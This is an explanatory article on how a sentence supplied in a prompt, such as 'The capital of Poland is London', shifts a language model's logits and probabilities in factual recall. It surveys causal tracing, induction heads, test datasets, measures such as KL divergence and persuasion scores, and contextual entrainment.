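# How New Information in a Prompt Changes a Language Model's Logits in Factual Recall

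## Next-token scores, memorised facts and facts given in a prompt

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Training on large amounts of text stores many facts in the model's numerical parameters, so it will usually continue "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Researchers call this factual recall. A model can also take an answer from its prompt, the text a user supplies, and that answer may differ from the one it learned in training. To study such disagreements, researchers compare the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes its probabilities, with and without the statement that supplies the answer in the prompt. They measure these scores at the output or at points inside the network.

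*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) introduced what is now the usual example: "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Warsaw is the memorised answer, which a model gives from training alone, and London is the in-context answer, which appears in the prompt. When the two differ, the prompt creates a knowledge conflict, which *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) defines as a contradiction between what a model has stored and what its context contains. Some authors also use the term for documents that contradict each other within one prompt, or for a model that answers differently when a user rephrases the question. Here it has only the first meaning.

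Whether the memorised answer or the prompt's answer is better depends on the case. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of a model whose training data names Argentina as men's football world champions, which was true until the 2026 final. A prompt reporting Spain's victory should override that memorised fact, but a false sentence that an attacker inserted into the prompt should not override what the model has memorised.

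### From tokens to probabilities

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) analyses GPT-2 and GPT-J, which have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. An answer may begin with a fragment, such as "Wash" for Washington, and many experiments compare only the first tokens of the two rival answers.

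The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds something to the vector at every token position and overwrites nothing. The running total at a position is its residual stream. Two kinds of component write to it:

- An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can draw on, and turns the matches between query and keys into weights that sum to one. It then adds up the value vectors from those positions in these proportions and writes the result into the stream.
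- An MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix.

In the Poland prompt, the model predicts the next token from the last position, the colon after "A". The residual stream there initially encodes only the colon and its place in the sequence. Any information from earlier in the prompt that affects the choice between Warsaw and London must reach this position through attention, because no other component moves information between positions.

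Since every component adds its output, the final vector at that colon is a sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out by unrolling the layers one after another:

x(final) = x(0) + Σ (attention output of layer ℓ + MLP output of layer ℓ)

Here x(0) is the starting vector and the sum runs over all layers. Each layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' outputs. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads per layer, so its final vector is the sum of the starting vector, 144 head outputs, 12 MLP outputs and some constants.

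To get from this vector to a prediction, the model applies the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector u for each token in the vocabulary. The product of u(London) with the final vector is London's logit, an unnormalised score. Because the final vector is a sum, the logit is one too:

z(London) = u(London)·x(0) + Σ u(London)·(head output) + Σ u(London)·(MLP output)

This is why researchers can speak of a head "adding 0.5 to London's logit". However, models rescale the stream before the unembedding, a step called layer normalisation. For one fixed input, as Barez and colleagues explain, this approximately multiplies every term by the same number, with constants that can be folded into neighbouring matrices. That number can differ between prompts, which complicates comparing them. Each term also covers only a component's direct effect on the logit. It leaves out the effect of what later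 layers compute from the component's output, which may be most of an early head's influence.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over the vocabulary:

P(London) = exp(z(London)) / Σ exp(z(t))

Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of each probability by the same factor, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. London's log-probability, log P(London), minus Warsaw's equals z(London) − z(Warsaw), because the shared denominator cancels. If London's logit were 16 and Warsaw's were 14, London would be e², or about 7.4, times as probable as Warsaw, whatever the logits of the other 50,000 tokens. Each city's own probability does depend on those other logits. If "The" had a logit of 20, because the model was about to begin a full sentence, both cities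 would have probabilities below 2 per cent.

### The account of recall from 2022 and 2023

The standard explanation of how Warsaw gets into the sum rests on two studies of GPT models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as one asking where the Space Needle is. The first run is normal, and the experimenter saves every internal vector. In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, which damages the prediction. The third run adds the same noise but restores one saved vector, to measure how much of the right answer's probability returns.

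The noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 of 48 and at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that position came from MLP blocks. Restoring their outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues inferred that middle-layer MLP blocks recall properties of the subject and that attention in higher layers copies them to the last position.

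Geva and colleagues worked out the order of the steps in recall by blocking attention between chosen positions. When they stopped the last position from attending to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation ("is the capital of"), lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, in earlier layers. They concluded that recall has three steps. First, early MLP blocks enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many attributes, which for Poland might include its language, currency and capital. Information about the relation then reaches the last position. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract the attribute that fits the relation. They examined only correct predictions and saw this kind of extraction in about 70 per cent of them, which leaves a sizeable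 share unexplained.

Later work has supported the general outline of this account, but not all of its details. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind confirmed it closely on a narrow task, recalling the sports of 1,500 athletes in Pythia 2.8B, a model with public training data. The first two layers combine the parts of the athlete's name at its last token, the MLP blocks of layers 2 to 6 look up the sport, and later heads read it out. When the team replaced the read-out stage with a linear classifier built from the weights of one head in layer 16, accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 per cent. The task is very easy for factual recall because there are only three sports to choose from.

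A model can evidently read out similar-looking facts in different ways. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tried to replace the model's computation between the subject's enriched vector and the answer with one linear map per relation. For 48 per cent of the 47 relations, the map reproduced the model's answers for most subjects. It did much worse for other relations, such as a company's chief executive, even though they tested it only on facts the model recalled correctly.

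MLP blocks may also play the leading role only in some model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models. The results for GPT and LLaMA models matched the earlier findings, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs had the larger effect. The evidence is somewhat mixed, because cutting those attention layers out of the restored path in a second test barely reduced the effect. Choe and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the second test, and a third test, in which they set the outputs to zero, again pointed to attention. We therefore can't assume that a Qwen model stores Warsaw where GPT-2 does. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that a component that passes a causal test may be one of several doing the same job, and that finding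 it does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

### Copying from the prompt

All these experiments used prompts without a rival answer. A rival answer in the prompt, such as London, affects the logits through a different mechanism. The best-understood mechanism of this kind is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If the text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, the head raises the logit of B. This works even on nonsense. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), when a prompt contains "Category 40 ids node struction" and then repeats the first four words, the model predicts "struction".

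Induction uses two attention heads in different layers. At each position, the earlier head writes information about the previous token. When A appears again after an earlier A B, the induction head's query matches the position of B, because the earlier head recorded there that the previous token was A. The induction head then copies B's identity into the residual stream at the current position, and the unembedding matrix converts it into a higher logit for B.

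Read literally, this rule does not produce London in the Poland prompt. The final token is a colon, and the previous colon, after "Q", was followed by "What", so the rule would predict "What". To answer London, the model has to connect the question about Poland's capital with the earlier sentence about it. If a prompt instead repeats its false sentence up to the missing word, the rule produces the in-context answer without using meaning. The amount of copying a test encourages therefore depends on its wording. Copying may not even require a repeated sequence. Niu and colleagues describe contextual entrainment, a tendency to score a token higher merely because it appeared earlier in the prompt.

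### The test materials

Four collections of prompts supply most of the evidence on how models treat a supplied fact.

| Collection | Example | Size | Knowledge conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | The Poland prompt above | 62,992 prompts | Yes |
| CounterFact "Redefine" | "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" | 10,000 prompts | Yes |
| LRE relations | "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", then a question about Nigeria's capital | 47 relations, 11,089 facts | No |
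| ParaConflict, short | "Lebron James plays the sport of tennis. Lebron James plays the sport of" | Six relations, about 200 or 500 facts each | Yes |
| ParaConflict, long | The same false claim in a passage of about 120 tokens, then the question | As above | Yes |

Yu and colleagues made the world-capital set by pairing 248 countries, and a few alternative names, with one another's capitals. They let the model write a whole sentence and checked which city it contained. Fouilhé and colleagues rebuilt the set with 47,299 prompts, dropping pairs in which the city meant to be false was also a correct answer.

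Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test model editing. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true fact with a false alternative that the model initially scored low. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, turned such records into prompts by putting the word "Redefine" and the false statement before the unfinished true one. They kept only facts with single-token answers that the model completed correctly when nothing contradicted them. Their template repeats the sentence word for word, as ParaConflict's short version does, so an induction head can copy the false answer from the first statement.

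The LRE relations come from Hernandez and colleagues and are named after the linear relational embeddings they were used to test. They cover factual, commonsense and linguistic knowledge and common biases. Niu and colleagues place a related fact, an irrelevant fact, a false fact or a single random word before a question about something else. The question never concerns the fact that the false statement contradicts, so even the false statement creates no knowledge conflict. These prompts are therefore a useful control. If a statement about Germany raises the logit for Moscow on a question about Nigeria, that rise cannot count as correct use of the statement.

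Li and colleagues' ParaConflict dataset covers facts about capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, and company founders and headquarters. Each fact comes with a clean prompt, one sentence that contradicts the fact, and a fluent paragraph that elaborates on the false claim.

The label "memorised answer" needs some care with all of these, because researchers often apply it to the true answer without checking that the model has stored it. When Fouilhé and colleagues ran their 31 models on ParaConflict questions with no false statement present, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the book authors correctly. If such a model follows a false statement about an author, it isn't overriding a memorised answer. The label is safer for capitals and official languages, where models of 1.4 billion parameters or more answered at least 85 per cent of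 questions correctly.

Suppose a model passes this check. It answers Warsaw when the prompt lacks the false sentence, and London's logit rises when the sentence is added. The logit could rise because the model used the sentence to link London to the capital of Poland. It could also rise just because the word "London" is in the prompt, which might have the same effect if the question were about Nigeria. Both effects add to the same logit, so the rise alone doesn't show whether the model used the statement, repeated a word, or did both.

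## Measuring how far a context moves the output distribution

Running a model on the same question with and without a supplied sentence gives two lists of logits. Several measures of the sentence's effect can be computed from these lists, and sometimes one shows a gain for an answer while another shows a loss.

In this example, a model has only three possible answers to the question about Poland's capital: Warsaw, London and Kraków. The context is the sentence "The capital of Poland is London." The logits in this table are invented, and the other rows are calculated from them.

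| | Warsaw | London | Kraków |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit without context | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Logit with context | 6.5 | 7 | 3 |
| Logit shift | +0.5 | +6 | 0 |
| Probability without context | 0.947 | 0.006 | 0.047 |
| Probability with context | 0.373 | 0.615 | 0.011 |
| Change in log-probability | −0.93 | +4.57 | −1.43 |

### Logits, log-probabilities and logit differences

The logit shift is a token's logit with the context minus its logit without it. Warsaw's logit shift is positive, but its probability falls from 0.947 to 0.373, because London's logit rises much more and the probabilities have to add up to one. Kraków's probability falls by three quarters even though its logit does not change.

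The change in log-probability takes this competition into account. For an answer a, a question q and a context c, it is

log p(a | c, q) − log p(a | q) = [z(a | c, q) − z(a | q)] − [log Z(c, q) − log Z(q)]

where Z is the denominator of the softmax. In the example log Z rises by 1.43, so each token's log-probability changes by its logit shift minus 1.43. The logarithms are natural ones, which makes the unit the nat.

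A more basic problem with logit shifts is that adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the logits with the context were 16.5, 17 and 13 instead of 6.5, 7 and 3, the logit shifts would be +10.5, +16 and +10, but every probability and every change in log-probability in the table would stay the same. The softmax doesn't fix this constant, so it can differ between two prompts, and their raw logits aren't strictly comparable.

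Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the raw logit "somewhat unprincipled" as a measure for this reason, though they find that it tends to work in practice. In activation patching, an experimenter overwrites some of a model's internal values with values saved from a run on another prompt. Measuring the effect of a patch raises the same difficulties as measuring the effect of a context. Subtracting the mean from each list of logits partly solves the problem by removing the constant. The shifts in the example become −1.67 for Warsaw, +3.83 for London and −2.17 for Kraków. In a real model, however, the mean covers some 50,000 tokens, most of them unrelated to the question, and a context that changes their logits will also change the centred shifts.

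The logit difference avoids the problem by comparing two answers within the same prediction. London's logit minus Warsaw's is −5 without the context and +0.5 with it, a change of 5.5, and adding 10 to both logits would not alter these values. Without the context, Warsaw is 148 times as probable as London; with it, London is 1.6 times as probable as Warsaw. When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Because a transformer's components add to the residual stream, each can easily change a logit difference by a fixed amount, but its effect on a probability depends on the starting probability. For example, adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. The logit difference is also unaffected by anything that raises both answers' logits equally, such as a cue that the next word is a city.

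The logit difference can mislead because it also rises when only the second answer's logit falls. Suppose a garbled context left all three cities with a logit of 3. The difference between London and Warsaw would go from −5 to 0, although nothing in the context favoured London. Checking Kraków would reveal this, since its probability would also rise to a third. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the answers individually and using several measures, which takes very little extra computation once the model has run.

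The choice of measure can even affect conclusions about where in the network recall happens. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and scored the results by both probability and logit difference. With the type of noise that Meng and colleagues used for causal tracing, the relative effect at the last token of the subject's name was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference. Swapping in a different subject instead of adding noise gave 4.33 and 1.22. Meng and colleagues measured probability, which probably explains some of that token's prominence in their results.

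A related quantity, the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), compares an answer's probability with that of all other answers combined. The context raises London's log-odds from −5.05 to +0.47, multiplying its odds by about 250. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used log-odds to study Llama-2 chat models that had to complete a factual sentence truthfully without saying a forbidden word. Forbidding the correct answer, such as "California" for the location of the Golden Gate Bridge, lowered its odds on average by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with forbidding a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues interpret a change in log-odds as a log Bayes factor, the strength of evidence that would shift an ideal Bayesian reasoner's log-odds by the same amount.

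Log-odds are especially useful when a context confirms the answer the model would already have given. If a context raised Warsaw's logit from 6 to 10 and left the other two unchanged, Warsaw's probability would rise from 0.947 to 0.999. Its log-probability would rise by only 0.05, because it was already close to its maximum of zero, while its log-odds would rise by 4.

### Comparing whole distributions

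The measures above require a researcher to name the answers of interest in advance. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence covers the whole distribution instead:

KL(p(A | c, q) || p(A | q)) = Σ p(a | c, q) log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

A stands for the answer, and the sum runs over its possible values a. The result is the average change in log-probability, weighted by the probabilities with the context. In the example it is 0.373 × (−0.93) + 0.615 × 4.57 + 0.011 × (−1.43), or about 2.45 nats. It is zero only if the context leaves every answer's probability unchanged, and it is never negative. By contrast, a change in logit difference can have either sign, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out, so positive and negative effects can cancel in an average.

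KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With the no-context distribution first, it is only 0.92 nats in the example, rather than 2.45. Almost all of the 2.45 comes from London, which is very improbable without the context and the most probable answer with it. Putting the no-context distribution first gives London little weight, because each answer is then weighted by its probability without the context. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) instead defines persuasion as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. It is 0.27 nats in the example, and its maximum is log 2, or about 0.69.

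None of these divergences depends on what the answers mean. The Wasserstein distance can. It treats probability as a quantity of material that has to be moved from one answer to another, at a cost that the researcher sets for each pair of answers:

W(p, r) = min Σ γ(a, b) × cost(a, b)

Here γ(a, b) is the amount of probability moved from answer a to answer b, and the minimum is over all ways of turning distribution p into distribution r. If every move has a weight of 1 per unit, the distance in the example is 0.61, because 0.573 has to move from Warsaw to London and 0.036 from Kraków to London. The weights can also differ between pairs of answers. If moves between two Polish cities had a weight of only 0.2, shifting 0.573 from Warsaw to Kraków would give a distance of 0.11, while shifting the same amount from Warsaw to London would give 0.573.

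### The persuasion and susceptibility scores

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, built two scores on the KL divergence. The persuasion score measures how much one context changes the answer to one question:

ψ(c, q) = KL(p(A | c, q) || p(A | q))

The susceptibility score describes the question. It is the average persuasion score over contexts, each weighted by its probability p(c):

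χ(q) = Σ p(c) ψ(c, q)

Earlier studies mostly counted how often a context changed the model's top answer, which misses changes in probability that leave the top answer the same. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a context that lowers an answer's probability from 95 to 51 per cent without changing the answer. In the Poland example, if London's logit had risen to 6 instead of 7, the model would still have answered Warsaw, although London's probability would have risen from 0.6 to 37 per cent.

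Du and colleagues show that the susceptibility score equals the mutual information between context and answer, which is the amount by which knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer. The equality depends on what p(A | q) stands for. It has to be the context-marginal distribution, the average of the model's predictions over all the contexts:

p(a | q) = Σ p(c) p(a | c, q)

This is how Du and colleagues define it. It generally differs from the distribution the model gives when the prompt contains no context, which is the more natural baseline for anyone asking what a context has changed. Liu and colleagues put the no-context distribution in its place partway through a derivation. With any such substitute r, the average persuasion score becomes

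average of KL(p(A | c, q) || r) = mutual information + KL(marginal || r)

The average persuasion score measured against the no-context distribution can be much larger than the mutual information. Suppose every prompt contains the London sentence. The average score is then 2.45 nats, but the mutual information is zero because a context that never varies carries no information about the answer. If half the prompts contain the sentence and the rest have no context, the average score is 1.22 nats and the mutual information is 0.27 nats. The average score measures how far contexts move the model from its answer without context, while the mutual information measures how much it matters which context the model gets.

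Du and colleagues took 122 relations, such as capitals and official languages, from YAGO, a large database of facts. For each relation, they collected 50 real entities and 50 fake ones whose names GPT-4 made up, and generated 600 contexts from templates. A third of the contexts were plain statements ("The capital of X is Y"), a third were assertive statements with a word such as "definitely", and a third were negations. They asked four questions about each entity, two open and two closed (yes or no). They tested six Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters.

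Each entity appeared in only six of the 600 contexts, and all contexts had equal weight in the susceptibility score. For a question about Poland, 594 of the 600 sentences would have been about other places. The score in these experiments therefore probably depends more on how much sentences about other entities affect the answer than on how readily the answer changes to match a claim about the entity in question.

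Du and colleagues tested the persuasion score by having the 6.9-billion-parameter model answer each question, then checking whether the contexts that changed its answer to the one they supported had higher scores than the others. Their scores were higher by a statistically significant margin for 59 per cent of the open questions but only 34 per cent of the closed ones, which is moderate support at best. The true answer to every closed question was yes, and Du and colleagues suspect that some contexts only made the model more confident of "Yes", which would raise the persuasion score without changing the answer. Scores for the two kinds of question are also hard to compare because mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty in the answer, which is at most 0.69 nats for a choice between yes and no.

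The clearest finding is that contexts that named the entity in the question were significantly more persuasive than contexts that did not. This held for 95 to 100 per cent of open queries and 83 to 100 per cent of closed ones, depending on the model, and the advantage grew with model size. The models therefore respond to more than the presence of extra text, although irrelevant words also have measurable effects. Assertive wording made contexts more persuasive on closed questions, most of all in the models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, but not consistently on open ones. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the word "definitely" may just make "Yes" more likely.

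They also expected models to be less susceptible to context when asked about familiar entities. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities had significantly lower susceptibility than fake ones for 73 of the 122 open queries and 61 of the closed ones. The smallest model showed no significant difference for any query. Among real entities, susceptibility on open questions fell somewhat as the entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, with a rank correlation of −0.23. Very familiar entities rarely had high susceptibility, while unfamiliar ones had both high and low scores.

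Computing these scores is slow because the model must run once for each of the 600 contexts. Liu and colleagues replaced the sampling with an estimate from the question alone. For a small change δ in the vectors that represent the input, the KL divergence is approximately ½ δᵀJδ. The matrix J, called the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the answer probabilities are to each direction of change. They used the sum of J's diagonal entries as the score. On 48,800 queries to Llama-3-8B models, this cut the computing time from ten hours to 20 minutes. For the instruction-tuned version, the rank correlation with the sampled scores was 0.76 on open queries and 0.47 on closed ones.

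The familiarity effect almost vanished under this estimate, with similar scores for real and fake entities, whereas sampled scores were still slightly lower for real ones. This disagreement may not mean much, but there is a concrete reason to trust the sampled scores more.

Adding a sentence is not a small change to the input, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical motivation for their assumptions about the average size and spread of δ.

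The score also depends on whether the prompt asks a question or gives an unfinished sentence to complete. With the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, the average sampled score was 0.27 nats for questions and 1.05 nats for unfinished sentences. An unfinished sentence allows many more continuations, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies more on the context.

### Giving the measure a direction

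A persuasion score measures how far a context moves the answer, but not in which direction. For example, Du and colleagues found that in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, "The capital of X is not Y" differed significantly in persuasiveness from the plain statement for 74 per cent of open queries, sometimes scoring higher and sometimes lower. The scores don't show whether the negation made Y less likely, as it should, or more likely.

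*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a starker case. A model assigns equal probability to four options, and two contexts are meant to persuade it of option A. One moves all the probability to A, and the other moves it all to B. The KL divergence is log 4, or 1.39 nats, for both contexts, although the second completely failed to persuade the model of A.

Their targeted persuasion score requires the researcher to specify a target distribution σ. It is the Wasserstein distance to the target without the context minus the distance with it:

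TPS = W(p(A | q), σ) − W(p(A | c, q), σ)

A positive score means that the context has brought the model closer to the target. In the basic version, the target puts all the probability on one answer a*, and moving probability there from any other answer costs 1 per unit. The distance to the target is then just the probability that is not yet on a*, so the score simplifies:

TPS = [1 − p(a* | q)] − [1 − p(a* | c, q)] = p(a* | c, q) − p(a* | q)

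The basic score is the change in the target's probability. For London in the running example it is 0.615 − 0.006, or about 0.61, and for Warsaw it is −0.57. In the case with four options, the successful context scores 0.75 and the failed one −0.25. Like any difference in probability, the score understates large relative changes between small probabilities. A context that raised London's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred would score only 0.01, although London's log-probability would rise by 9.2.

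Other versions give larger moves more weight. For ratings from 0 to 9, Nguyen and colleagues weight a move by the difference between the two ratings divided by 9, so a model that goes from 3 to 7 gets credit for approaching a target of 9. For words and phrases, they base the weight on the distance between vectors that represent their meanings.

They first tried the basic score on 500 questions about official languages, with contexts that contradicted the true answer. Scores for Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct were generally higher when the model's answer followed the context, but some contexts had high scores even though the answer did not follow them. The answers were greedy, meaning the model always chose the most probable next token.

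In a second study, the model had to choose which of four meanings a word has, with example sentences as contexts. For "run", the model initially put 93 per cent of its probability on "move fast by using one's feet". The basic score was high for sentences that pointed to any of the other three meanings. The version with graded costs gave lower scores to meanings close to the original one. Across 100 words, the scores towards the intended meaning were significantly positive for 92.25 per cent of the meanings.

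The strongest evidence for the score comes from experiments on film ratings. Nguyen and colleagues gave the models ten invented reviews of a film, nine positive and one negative, and moved the negative review through all ten positions. They looked for positions whose scores lay unusually far from the median. In four sizes of Qwen-2.5, a negative review in first or last place shifted the model away from a high rating significantly more than one in the middle. This effect was not visible in the greedy ratings, and the basic score showed it less clearly than the graded one. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model behaved similarly, but Gemma 7B showed no clear effect.

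The sign of the score was also useful when Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct placed sentences from British party manifestos on a left-right scale, with the average expert rating as the target. Adding a long technical definition moved the model towards the experts by only 0.011 on average for social policy and 0.016 for economic policy. Five worked examples moved it 0.062 towards the experts on social policy but 0.072 away from them on economic policy. A KL divergence would have been positive in both cases, so it would not have shown this difference in direction.

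### Answers longer than one token

All the measures so far need a distribution over answers, but a model outputs only a distribution over next tokens. Du and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both used the next-token distribution as an approximation, because estimating the probabilities of whole answers takes much more computation. Both teams warn that this is unreliable when the memorised and in-context answers begin with the same token. For example, if a prompt states that India's capital is New York, a tokenizer may split both "New York" and "New Delhi" into "New" and a second token. The logit of "New" then can't show which city the model gives a higher probability.

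Conversely, one answer can have several first tokens. "Warsaw" with a leading space is usually a different token from "Warsaw" without one. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) handles this by adding the probabilities of the common variants of a word, with and without a capital letter and a leading space. The summing has to happen after the softmax, because adding the logits would not give the logit of the combined answer.

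Chat models create a bigger difficulty because their replies often begin with something other than the answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six chat models multiple-choice questions. They compared the option each model chose in its written reply with the option letter that had the highest first-token probability. On general-knowledge questions, the two differed 51 per cent of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, 13 per cent for the 70-billion version and 9 per cent for Mixtral. On opinion questions, the rate for the 7-billion Llama reached 66 per cent. Some replies opened with a phrase such as "Sure", and others were refusals.

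In one of their experiments, the instructions contained a made-up example ending in "Answer: C". The first-token method then gave C about 85 per cent of the time for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 32 per cent under an instruction without the example. The answers in the model's written replies were spread much more evenly. The C in the prompt thus strongly shifted the first-token probabilities without a matching effect on what the model wrote. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise reports that written answers change less than first-token choices when the prompt changes, except in a Mistral model whose first tokens usually matched its text. These experiments used chat models from 2023 and early 2024, and the mismatch was smaller in larger models. Prompts that end just before the answer, such as "The capital of Poland is", also leave less room for a preamble.

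The direct solution is to score the whole answer. The probability of an answer with tokens a₁ to aₙ is a product, and its log-probability is a sum:

log p(a | c, q) = Σ log p(aᵢ | c, q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

The experimenter feeds the model the answer one token at a time and records the probability of each token given those before it. This separates New York from New Delhi at the second token. The answer's total probability is the product of these token probabilities, so longer answers tend to score lower. Researchers therefore often divide the total log-probability by the number of tokens, as in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025), which compares the average log-probability per token of prompts and responses.

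Dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens can reverse a ranking. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.6, and a two-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. Their total log-probabilities are −0.51 and −0.80, so the one-token answer ranks higher. But the two-token answer averages −0.40 per token, so it ranks higher after the division. The difference between two such averages is also no longer the log of the ratio of the answers' probabilities. The problem mostly goes away when researchers compare the same answer with and without a context, because its length is the same both times and dividing by it only changes the scale.

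Measures that need a full distribution also need candidate answers whose probabilities add up to one. Nguyen and colleagues ensure this by defining their score over a set of strings in which no string is the beginning of another and every possible output begins with one of them. The strings can contain different numbers of tokens. The set must be finite, so the score suits multiple-choice questions and ratings better than free-form answers.

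Even whole-answer scoring treats "London" and "It is London" as different answers. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, tried to solve this with a Coherent Persuasion score, which compares groups of answers with the same meaning. They sample ten answers to the question without the context and ten with it, and a second language model sorts each set into groups by meaning. For each group they average the model's next-token distributions over all the tokens of its answers. The score is the average KL divergence over all pairs that combine a group from the no-context set with a group from the other set:

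CP = (1 / (R × U)) Σ KL(p(group r without context), p(group u with context))

R and U are the numbers of groups in the two sets. The no-context distribution comes first here but second in the persuasion score, so the values of the two measures are not directly comparable.

Because the score averages over all pairs, it can be above zero even when the context has changed nothing. If a model sometimes answers Warsaw and sometimes Kraków in both conditions, the pairs that match one city with the other add to the score. Models that give more varied answers may get higher scores for this reason alone. Among the three models that Marjanović and colleagues tested, Llama 2 had both the most varied answers and the highest Coherent Persuasion scores.

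One study compared facts that never change with facts that change over time and facts that people dispute, using edits to Wikidata and Wikipedia as a guide. The researchers were surprised to find that contexts with a replaced answer were most persuasive for the unchanging facts. Llama 2's average score was 6.9 for these, 6.6 for changing facts and 5.6 for disputed ones, and Mistral and Qwen2 showed the same order. The differences between the first two groups are small, but Llama 2 also switched to the context's answer more often for unchanging facts (78 per cent of cases) than for changing ones (61 per cent). Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that this is a practical problem for systems that look up documents and add them to the prompt, because a context is least likely to change the model's answer on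 the facts that most often need updating.

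## Why words in the prompt gain probability even when irrelevant

To find out how much a word gains just from being in the prompt, Niu and colleagues put one of four kinds of context before questions about something else. They used 15 of the 47 LRE relations, leaving out those that were too obscure or not relevant to distraction. For a question about the colour of a mango's inside, the contexts were:

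- Related: a true fact of the same kind, "On the inside, bananas are white."
- Irrelevant: a true fact of another kind, "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."
- Random: a single word from a collection of American English texts, such as "Promotion".
- Counterfactual: a false statement about another subject, "On the inside, bananas are green."

They recorded the logits of the correct answer (orange) and of the distractor, the word from the context that competes with it (white, Ottawa, Promotion or green). The distractor's logit rose with every kind of context in all five models: GPT-2 XL, two sizes of Llama 2, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Niu and colleagues call this contextual entrainment. Paired t-tests, which compare the same question with and without the context, found every shift statistically significant. That is not a demanding standard with up to 100,000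 prompts per relation, many of which reuse the same few dozen facts, so the sizes of the shifts are more informative. These are the averages for the base Llama-3.1-8B:

| Context | Distractor's logit | Correct answer's logit | Distractor's gain relative to the correct answer | Distractor's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 8.94 → 13.02 | 16.72 → 17.47 | 3.33 | 0.48% → 3% |
| Irrelevant | 3.05 → 7.96 | 16.68 → 15.45 | 6.14 | 0.008% → 0.25% |
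| Random | 3.19 → 7.19 | 16.69 → 15.52 | 5.17 | 0.034% → 0.35% |

The relative gain, which I have calculated from the logits, does not depend on the constant that softmax leaves undetermined.

 Related facts raise both logits, so by this measure they favour the distractor less than a random word does.

For irrelevant and random contexts, the distractor's average probability rose by a factor of between 10 and 100 in all five models. For related facts, which start from a higher probability, the factor was between 4 and 7. In Llama-3.1-8B, a random word's average probability rose from 0.034 per cent to only 0.35 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the correct answer. Probabilities vary widely around these averages. A logit 13.5 below the correct answer's corresponds to about a millionth of its probability, so most of the initial 0.034 per cent must come from a few words that were already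 fairly likely.

A context that doesn't contain the answer can still make the model more likely to give it. Llama-3.1-8B tends to continue "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but a sentence about Russian being spoken in Russia moves it towards "Spanish". Niu and colleagues attribute this to the hint about the topic. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the language questions irrelevant facts raised the correct answer's probability as much as related ones did, from 23 to 56 per cent. On questions about currencies, only related facts helped.

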